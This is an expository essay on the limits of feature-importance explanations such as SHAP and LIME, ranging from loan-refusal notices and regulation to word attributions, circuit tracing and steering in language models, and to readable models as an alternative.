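Replacing importance scores with counterfactuals doesn't guarantee good advice. A counterfactual is true of the model on the day of the decision, but the applicant has to act on it months later, and a change in their income, debt or job can affect the others.

Barocas and colleagues also argue that trying to fix these problems creates others. To recommend changes that suit the applicant, a lender would have to learn more about the applicant's life, which conflicts with the aim of respecting their autonomy. Lenders also gain power because they choose which of many true explanations to give. Useful explanations also reveal how the model decides. Anyone who knows that the lender's formula is linear can draw a line through the first two rows of the table and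 find the exact boundary between approval and refusal for every applicant.

### Advice that has to jump

People often want explanations to be robust, meaning that a tiny change in someone's data should change the scores only slightly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can in general be both robust and recourse sensitive. Recourse is the ability to get a different decision by changing something, and a method is recourse sensitive if its scores point users towards a change that would help them, given their own goals.

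An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender offers loans of up to €4,000 or at least €6,000 and refuses requests in between, and applicants are willing to change the amount by up to €1,000. Someone who asks for €4,900 can succeed only by asking for less, so the score should be negative, while someone who asks for €5,100 can succeed only by asking for more, so the score should be positive. If the score changes smoothly between these two amounts, it must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant with a score of zero gets no direction from it, even though everyone in that range could get a loan by changing the amount.

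Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their result also covers counterfactuals, because the recommended change can be written as one number per feature. Good advice is still possible for some models. In the formula with income and debt, the helpful directions are the same for everyone, so the scores can reflect them without changing abruptly between similar applicants.

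When the two properties conflict, an applicant should usually prefer recourse. In the loan example, nearly identical people get opposite advice, but both pieces of advice are correct. One solution Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to give several attributions instead of one. The person asking for €5,000 could then learn that either direction works.

### The Apple Card and the view from a regulator

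In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, even though the model didn't take gender as an input. New York's financial regulator investigated and concluded that the lender had not broken fair-lending law, because differences in spouses' data explained the alleged inequities.

Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who review models at the Bank of England, use the case in *Explainability in machine learning* to argue that attribution methods struggle to explain such outcomes. They were writing on the staff blog, which doesn't necessarily represent the Bank's views. A woman could have learned from an accurate list of reasons that her credit record had lowered her limit, but not whether women in general got lower limits than comparable men, because that takes data on many customers. An accurate reason is therefore poor evidence about discrimination,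 even if the lender hides nothing.

Such comparisons now matter less in US credit law. The CFPB issued a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its *Regulations and policy* page. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact (unintentionally putting a protected group at a disadvantage).

Cickovic and Serafino also tested whether attribution methods rank features correctly. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the resulting rankings with the true weights. Over 500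 repetitions, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and some rankings were partly reversed.

This is a serious concern for anyone who wants to learn what makes borrowers default, but it is weaker evidence that refusal notices are inaccurate. The researchers used the true weights to generate the data, while Regulation B concerns the factors that the lender's model scored. When features are correlated, a model can predict well with weights that differ from the true ones, and a score that matches the model's weights would be correct for a notice.

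One proposed remedy is to group related features, such as the loan amount and the monthly repayment, and report one score for each group. This should make the reasons more stable, but a group label such as "credit behaviour" may be too vague for a law that demands specific reasons. Another suggestion is to change the inputs in a structured way and see how the output changes, which is close to what the Court of Justice had in mind.

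### Is it enough to meet the legal duty?

A lender could defend importance scores by arguing that the law requires lenders to give reasons, not advice. In the United States, the official interpretation supports this argument. It doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted, and it allows comparisons with either group of applicants. Interventional SHAP extends the same kind of comparison to models without separate points for each factor. The resulting notice can also be useful, because an applicant who has never been bankrupt but reads "bankruptcy" knows what to dispute.

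The defence is weaker when features interact. With a scorecard, everyone can agree on how many points the applicant lost on a factor once they have chosen a comparison group. But the Shapley value divides the joint effects of interacting features by a rule that no regulator has specified. A feature that helped decide the case can score zero, so a lender that leaves it off the notice may unknowingly omit a principal reason.

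Supporters of the duty also expect more from it than a list of factors. The National Consumer Law Center wants people to have a chance to fix errors and to "improve their prospects". Applicants who see "debt" listed as a reason will naturally read it as a suggestion to pay some off, whatever the lender meant.

In the EU, the defence has less support because the Court of Justice tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision. National courts could still accept a list of scores in plain language, since the Court's suggestion about changes in the data is not a requirement. SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls such technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

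A lender can use scores to choose the reasons for a rejection, show the applicant the data so that they can find errors, and run the model on changed inputs to find out what would have led to approval. For this applicant, the last step adds a sentence to the letter saying that a debt of 3.5 would have been enough under the current formula.

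## Do the same limits apply to large language models?

The lender's formula takes two numbers and returns one, whereas a large language model takes a prompt of any length and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before computing importance scores for that answer, someone has to decide what counts as a feature, what it means to remove one, and which number to divide among the features.

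A language model's inputs are tokens, but people think in larger units. The software that cuts text into tokens often splits a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 into several pieces. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) therefore scored whole words when auditing language models that choose between fixed answers. Scoring tokens instead changed the results by at most 0.03. In a long prompt, a feature can also be a sentence or a section.

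Words are harder to remove than features such as income. SHAP can hide an applicant's income by substituting another person's, but a word has no such natural substitute. Deleting it can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a mask symbol gives many models a kind of input they were not trained on, which is the same problem as the impossible applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling scores faithful only if they predict the effects of changes that the model was trained on, which rules out the usual methods of deleting or masking words.

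If the answer is a single word, the scores can divide up its probability. For a long answer, researchers usually compare the original text with what the model writes from a shortened prompt, so they need a measure of similarity. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that the choice of measure affects which methods look faithful. Methods that match words did better when the measure was closeness between sentences, because the texts shared words. Removing important sentences also had a limited effect, since a model can write a plausible biography from memory.

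### "Not bad"

Suppose a model judges whether a two-word film review is positive.

| Words shown | Chance of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| not | 40% |
| bad | 10% |
| not bad | 80% |

The Shapley values, in percentage points, are

$$\text{not}:\ \tfrac12(40-50)+\tfrac12(80-10)=30,\qquad \text{bad}:\ \tfrac12(10-50)+\tfrac12(80-40)=0.$$

The scores add up to the rise from 50% to 80%, as completeness requires. But "bad" scores zero, although deleting it would halve the chance of a positive rating. The score of 30 for "not" is also a poor guide to the word's effect in other reviews. If the model gives "good" a 90% chance of a positive rating and "not good" a 20% chance, then "not" scores −40 in "not good".

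The two words matter mainly as a pair. Their interaction is what they do together beyond the sum of what each does alone:

$$v(\text{not bad})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{bad})+v(\text{none})=80-40-10+50=80.$$

Any list of one score per word has to leave this out. Adding the score for "not" to the starting 50% predicts 80% for "not" alone, but the real figure is 40%. Delaunay measured how well such sums fit a real model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the median case, the sums accounted for about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities across shortened versions of the text.

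Some interactions link different parts of a prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with some evidence. Highlighting the name "Rodney" doesn't show that the model relied on finding the same name in both places. Scoring pairs of words would show this, but a prompt of 200 words has 19,900 pairs.

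### Shapley scores against removing one word at a time

The simplest alternative to Shapley values is leave-one-out, which deletes each word alone and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Delaunay compared the two on 100 texts by deleting the highest-scoring words, from 1% to 50% of each text. When the scores came from Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, the probability fell by 0.48 to 0.60 on average, depending on the model. Kernel SHAP was significantly more faithful than leave-one-out and about as faithful as LIME.

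In one invented hospital note, the patient has a drooping face and slurred speech, and the model gives a 98.7% chance that the case needs immediate care. Either sign is enough for a high probability, so deleting any single word lowers it by less than one percentage point. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, ranked "glasses" and "arrived" among the top five words. Kernel SHAP, which also deletes words in groups, ranked "slurred" first.

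Delaunay also planted rules, such as an instruction to classify a note as urgent if it contains the code word "saffron", to know which words should score highest. For models that followed the rule, the table shows the share of top-scoring words that were the real code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
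| Any of three words is enough | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Shapley values find the code words under all three rules, but they don't show which rule applies. If two words together take the probability from 0 to 1, each scores one half whether either is enough or both are necessary. The interaction between the words differs between these cases: it is −1 if either is enough and +1 if both are necessary. Once the two words were known, the sign of the interaction was right in 98% to 100% of tests.

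This information can help someone predict what the model will do next. In a small test with 55 notes, four other language models tried to predict one model's decisions. The largest was right 80% of the time, both without an explanation and with Shapley scores for single words, and 98% of the time when it also saw the signs of the interactions. A second model improved from 75% to 96%, but the other two barely improved. Nobody has repeated this test with human readers.

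People can also easily mistake an explanation that looks right for a faithful one. On one small model, 55% of the top words from leave-one-out came from the sentences with the clinical signs, compared with 48% for Kernel SHAP. A doctor judging by eye might therefore prefer leave-one-out, even though it was the less faithful method.

The tests of faithfulness also have faults. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. If a method gave every word a score of 0.9, the test would keep most of the prompt and the method would do well, even though its scores don't rank the words. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that the test keeps the same amount of text for every method.

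Results also depend on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested word scores on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On the paper's measure of faithfulness, a common gradient method scored 29.2 for questions about a passage but only 1.7 for film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. The paper's own method did best on both tasks, while all the other methods did much worse on the reviews than on the questions.

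### Scoring the parts of a programming request

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a method that scores parts of a programming request, such as the task description and each special condition, rather than single words. It deletes different combinations of parts, has the model write the program again, and measures how similar each new program is to the original. A part's score is its share of that similarity. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 parts reduces the number of possible combinations from $2^{200}$ to 256.

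To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers added an irrelevant part to each request, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the added part should score close to zero. The table shows the range of average scores for the added part across four models and two tasks (writing code and summarising it).

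| Added part | FeatureSHAP | Random scores | Scores guessed by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense sentence | 0.010–0.049 | 0.161–0.194 | not tested |
| Part of another request | 0.009–0.035 | 0.146–0.190 | 0.014–0.031 |

FeatureSHAP passed, but the test is easy. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero for any part that never changes the output. GPT-5 mini did almost as well by reading only the request and the answer, without running the model on any altered request. The test also doesn't check whether the high scores are correct.

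Vitale and colleagues then showed six explanations to 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students and about a fifth from industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. However, participants rated faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts seemed the most important to them, which measures plausibility. The study had no group without highlights and did not check whether the highlights helped anyone judge the code more accurately. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

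The choice of output causes another problem. As Vitale and colleagues acknowledge, two programs can look alike but behave differently. If deleting a condition changes one symbol in the program, the condition gets a low score because the text is nearly the same, even if that symbol determines whether the program works.

### Scoring the model's internal parts

Much recent research looks inside the model instead. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% were about concepts inside models and 18% were about feature attribution.

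At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a much longer list:

$$x\approx b+z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots$$

Here $b$ is a constant and most of the $z_k$ are zero. Researchers also call the directions features, but we call them components to avoid confusion with the model's inputs. Researchers label each component by the texts on which it is active, such as texts about baseball.

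An attribution graph shows how a model's components affect each other and the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, builds the graph from a replacement model, in which readable components replace the layers that process each token separately. Each link has a number that measures the direct effect of one component on another. For a given prompt, the method freezes attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. This makes the replacement model linear, so the numbers on the links into a component add up exactly to its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

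This is completeness again, and linearity removes the ambiguity about how to divide the credit. But the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. In "not bad", attention brings the two words together, so the graph would not explain why the model connected them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this step.

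The graph also describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. What the components miss appears in the graph as error nodes, which have no readable meaning. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs had a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. Roughly speaking, 62% of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through components without going through an error node. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

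Replacement models can match the original's output much more closely than this. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. But two models can produce the same output through different computations, so this agreement doesn't show that the graph is right.

### Changing a component to check the claim

Researchers can test an internal component by switching it off or turning it up while the prompt stays the same. This eases the earlier problem that checking a word's score requires changing the text, which can produce a strange sentence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan their rhymes. A claim about planning could fail in this study, because a component had to predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it, and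 changing the component had to affect that word.

The baseline problem remains, because someone has to choose what value to set a component to, and an extreme value can produce activations that never occur in normal use. The list of components is also a choice, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different components. Suppressors also remain a problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) warn that the weights used to detect a component may reflect more than the concept, so they represent the component by its direction $d_k$ instead.

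### Using components to steer a model

If a component really represents baseball, turning it up should make the model write about baseball. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this for 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text (using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) and steer the model towards it. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

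| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, component chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not applicable |

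Sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting one average from another, and far worse than asking the model. Poor labels explain part of this, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because using labelled examples to choose components greatly improved detection, though it did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with a better way to label components. They matched the components to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each component. On several of the sites' topics, the components steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier test, but overall they still steered less well than prompting.

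The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA figures come from the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between components and labels for each topic. Their results show that some components have the effects their labels suggest, but not that most do.

They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in checking labels. If turning up a component labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right. This check is an advantage over word scores, but a user might also want to know whether the component contributed to a particular answer. To find out, a researcher still has to switch the component off for that prompt and see whether the answer changes.

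## When is an importance score the right tool, and what can be used instead?

Importance scores work best for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. Suppose the lender's formula also rewards time in the current job, with one point per year up to a limit of five:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt + min(years, 5)

The formula is no longer linear, but revealing the years still moves the output by the same amount whatever else is known. The interventional SHAP score for the years is therefore the points an applicant earns for them minus the average points. If the average is 3, the SHAP score is −2 after one year, +1 after four, and +2 from the fifth year on. A plot of these scores against the years climbs until five and then goes flat, which is the lender's rule moved down by 3. In general, if

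$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

and each $f_j$ averages zero, the interventional score of feature $j$ is exactly $f_j(x_j)$. Someone who knows that the model is additive can read from the plot what would happen if the feature changed.

Few complicated models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive within a group of similar cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) that the scores can be used to detect this. The test is how much each feature's score varies among cases in the group that share the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most $\varepsilon$ for each of $d$ features, some additive model matches the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With 10 features and a variance of 0.0001, the root mean squared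 error is at most 0.1. That is a large error for a probability, so the guarantee is useful only when the variance is tiny.

Sarpong and Commey think SHAP is best suited to tabular data. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values quickly, which removes sampling error. They recommend using the interventional version by default, and also discussing the conditional version when features are correlated for a structural reason, such as one column being calculated from another.

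### A first look that needs a second test

Even when a model is far from additive, its scores can suggest where to look. In the horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a corner, and editing the copyright tag there confirmed that the model was relying on it. At the Siemens factory, heatmaps helped workers find more of the defective boards, and the workers could check each highlighted spot.

Scores can also expose errors in the data. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the charts showed a jump at that age. A developer who notices such a jump can count how many records have exactly that value.

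Afroogh and colleagues describe a case that shows why the second test matters. A language model chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology patients, and deleting the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores made it much less accurate. But experts found that these words often didn't include the clinically decisive terms. The model may have relied on the wrong words, the scores may have been incomplete, or the deletion test may have missed something. Changing only the decisive terms and rerunning the model would help distinguish these possibilities.

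Scores can also help a lender monitor a model after deployment. Suppose a supplier starts reporting debts in a unit 100 times smaller, so the average debt goes from 4 to 400. Against the old baseline, the average score for debt drops from 0 to −2 × (400 − 4) = −792. The same mistake in shoe size, which the formula ignores, would change no scores. Checking the average of every column would catch both mistakes, but the scores also show which one affects decisions.

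If a recession made people with the same debts default more often, the predictions would get worse but the scores would stay the same, because SHAP doesn't use recorded outcomes. To detect this, the lender has to compare predictions with actual repayments.

Some developers use importance scores during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (cited by Sarpong and Commey) penalised models for large gradients on features that people had marked as irrelevant. The resulting models were accurate and avoided relying on those features.

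Such successes are not routine. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them, and 38.2% of the practitioners in their survey had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides a score should also state what readers can conclude from it. They imagine a doctor who is using a model to predict whether a patient has chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP score of −0.22. The doctor wants to decide whether to trust the prediction, and might draw several conclusions:

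- *Stability:* similar patients of about the same age have similar scores.
- *Extrapolation:* a 53-year-old has a score of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- *Monotonicity:* the scores rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age.

A doctor might also conclude that age has this effect on the disease itself. The researchers call this another common misinterpretation, but their card doesn't deal with it.

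Several models were trained on real heart-disease records. In a random forest with no limit on tree depth, patients of nearly the same age had both positive and negative scores for age, so one patient's score was little help in predicting another's. The scores from a model made of 100 shallow trees looked much more consistent, and most patients around 43 had scores between −0.3 and −0.1.

Even with the shallow trees, the plot could mislead. Among one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the score for age tended to be higher in older patients. But when the researchers raised this one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell.

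A model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose being ten years older lowers the output by 0.1 for the 20% of patients who have chest pain during exercise, and raises it by 0.4 for everyone else. The average effect is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.3. The score for age averages this effect with the effect for the particular patient. For a patient with chest pain, the age score therefore rises by ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1, while the score for chest pain falls by 0.2. The prediction falls by 0.1, but a doctor who looks only at the plot for age sees a rise.

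The proposed card starts with the prediction and describes the group of similar patients it covers, which in one example is men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325, among other limits. For each feature, the card plots these patients' scores with a fitted curve and two dotted lines. To draw the lines, the software varies the feature for each patient, records how the prediction changes, and shifts the resulting curve to pass through that patient's score. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves. The plot is a fair guide to what the model would do if the feature changed when the lines are close together, but if they are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read it that way.

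The lines cover only the patients whose data the software used, so a new patient with similar values could fall outside them. The card's most useful information also comes from running the model on changed inputs. A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict for this patient at 53 could look at the patient's curve and ignore the scores.

Cards take more work because the provider has to design one for each kind of explanation and each use. Günther and colleagues also made a card for a refused loan applicant, which is easier to read. It tells the applicant that savings above 100 Deutschmarks would be enough, as long as they don't open a checking account. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical, and they haven't yet tested whether either card prevents misunderstandings.

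### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items for studies that use importance scores. The items fall into three groups:

- *The question:* the model and the output it explains (such as a probability or log-odds), what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- *The method:* the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error.
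- *The evidence:* a check that the scores depend on what the model learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

These items would explain why one report gives the lender's applicant −3 and −4 while another gives −4.25 and −2.75. Reporting them can take only a few lines, as in an invented example about credit risk. The model there is a set of boosted trees with 14 features, the scores divide up the probability of default, and the baseline is 1,000 past cases. The example also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It doesn't fully meet its own standard, because it reports a measure of faithfulness but none of stability.

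A study can complete this checklist and still produce scores that help nobody. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions that address usefulness more directly. Does the paper define what the explanation is for? Could an experiment refute its claims? Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal? Does it name a concrete use? Does it test the method with people in that setting?

The claim "SHAP helps loan officers trust the model" does not answer these questions well. A better claim, which an experiment could disprove, is that officers who see SHAP scores overrule more of the model's wrong refusals than officers who see only its predictions.

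### Matching the tool to the question

| Question | Suitable tool | Main cost | What a score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this prediction's gap from a baseline divide among the features? | Importance scores | Someone has to choose and justify the baseline and value function | The answer itself |
| What would the model do if a feature changed? | Running the model on changed inputs | Access to the model, and many runs if several features change | Which features to try first |
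| Does the model rely on a shortcut? | Tests on altered data or data from another source | Someone has to suspect the shortcut or collect new data | A place to look |
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Approval and error rates by group | Records of group membership and outcomes | Features that might account for a gap |
| Is this prediction right? | Checking the evidence in the case | An expert's time | Where to look, if the evidence is easy to check |
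| Does the feature affect the outcome in the world? | An experiment or a causal study | Time, money and causal assumptions | A hypothesis |
| How does the whole model work? | A model that people can read | Effort, and sometimes accuracy | An accurate plot, if the model is nearly additive |

The simplest direct query is a response curve, which shows the output for one case as one feature changes. For the applicant with an income of 4, the original formula gives scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 for debts of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The pass mark is 5, so the applicant would fail with a debt of 4 and pass with a debt of 3. The person asking still has to decide what else should change along with the debt. For example, if reducing it takes two years, the applicant will also be two years older. The applicant also needs the lender's help to draw the curve.

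In Clark and colleagues' study of cats and dogs, networks that relied on a watermark as a shortcut did much worse once it stopped predicting the animal. That drop in performance measures how much the shortcut mattered. But the heatmaps for these networks gave the watermark about as much importance as the heatmaps for networks that hadn't learned the shortcut.

Developers who prefer to use scores can first test the scoring method on a planted shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text models by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant words that predict the label, confirm that the model uses them, and check whether the method ranks them near the top. The result is only useful if the planted shortcut resembles the one the developer is worried about.

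An auditor looking for sex discrimination can compare how often the lender approves men and women, and how often it refuses men and women who would have repaid. The second comparison is harder because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A gap in approval rates can also come from differences in income, so the auditor may compare applicants with similar finances, or change the recorded sex and run the model again. Importance scores can suggest which features to examine, but they don't measure the gap.

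### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should make important decisions with models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin says that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the features are meaningful. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The project gained more from examining the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

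Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

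An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases. With $\lambda=0.01$, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether simple models can match complicated machine learning. Rudin writes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predict rearrest about as well as readable ones.

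More recent comparisons partly support the claim about accuracy. Explainable boosting machines are additive models that learn a curve for each feature and sometimes a joint effect for a pair of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that they are competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

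*XNNTab* (2025) reports less uniform results. It compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On four datasets, the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.04 of the best black box. On the other three, it was behind by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be readable, was at most 0.02 behind the best black box on six datasets and 0.06 behind on the seventh. But a network's learned components are harder to read than three rules.

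Rudin's next premise is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would do everything the original model does, and nobody would need the original. An approximation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history.

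This premise applies to LIME more than to SHAP, because an exact SHAP score correctly reports one summary of the model's outputs rather than imitating the model. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Another premise, that explanations leave out too much, matters more for SHAP. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

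COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see this at once if the model were readable. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the answers, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform. This is easier to defend because "equally well" is hard to define. A lender might call a drop in performance of half a percentage point negligible or very expensive, but a regulator could see the figure either way.

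Readable models have drawbacks too, as Rudin acknowledges. They take expertise and computing time to build, and companies that sell predictions would earn less from a model that anyone can copy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

A readable model can also give a false impression of the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different algorithms can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) suggests choosing among equally good additive models partly by what suits the user. That may make a model easier to read, but it gives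 no reason to think its curves are true. People can also misread a clear model, like the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tables of data like the lender's. For images, Rudin claims only that models can be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy. Rudin also signed the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which says that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, including large language models. For those models, explanations computed after training are often the only ones available.

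### What should researchers work on?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They want researchers to prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding.

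They answer the objection that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on. They want clear goals and tests for future methods, which doesn't require theorems about the present ones. They also answer the objection that new methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They accept that quick results are useful, but expect clear principles to prevent more wasted effort in the long run.

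The third objection is that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since everyone could see predictions improving, and explainability has no such measure. This is their best argument, but it is also a reason to run more experiments. The factory study compared workers with and without heatmaps and measured the difference without settling what an explanation is.

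Afroogh and colleagues go further and say that the field should stop trying to explain black boxes to end users. They argue that a simplified explanation is either complete, which makes the black box unnecessary, or incomplete, in which case another model has to explain the gap, and so on endlessly. But it doesn't follow that an incomplete explanation needs another model. A street map leaves out most of a city, and people use it without a second map to explain what is missing. They do need to know what the map shows, and an explanation card is meant to give users the same information about an explanation.

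Their evidence about people is more persuasive. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, but they may not have made accuracy worse, since the bias alone could account for the whole loss.

In place of the present programme, Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work:

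- having experts test and certify a system's outputs
- working out when an AI's output counts as scientific knowledge
- adapting systems to particular groups of users
- studying models' internals for developers.

They compare certification to medicine, where patients safely take acetaminophen although its mechanism isn't fully understood. They argue against keeping explanations and having experts check them, because approving an unfaithful explanation produces "expert-endorsed misinformation".

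Both proposals allow developers to use tools like SHAP for debugging, and both call for tests in the setting where people will use a system. They differ on whether better explanations for end users are worth pursuing.

Certification takes many hours of expert work, and experts have to repeat it when the model or the population changes. It can show that a lender's model is reliable on average, but a certificate for the whole system doesn't include what a refused applicant needs to know, which is what data the lender used and whether they were correct.
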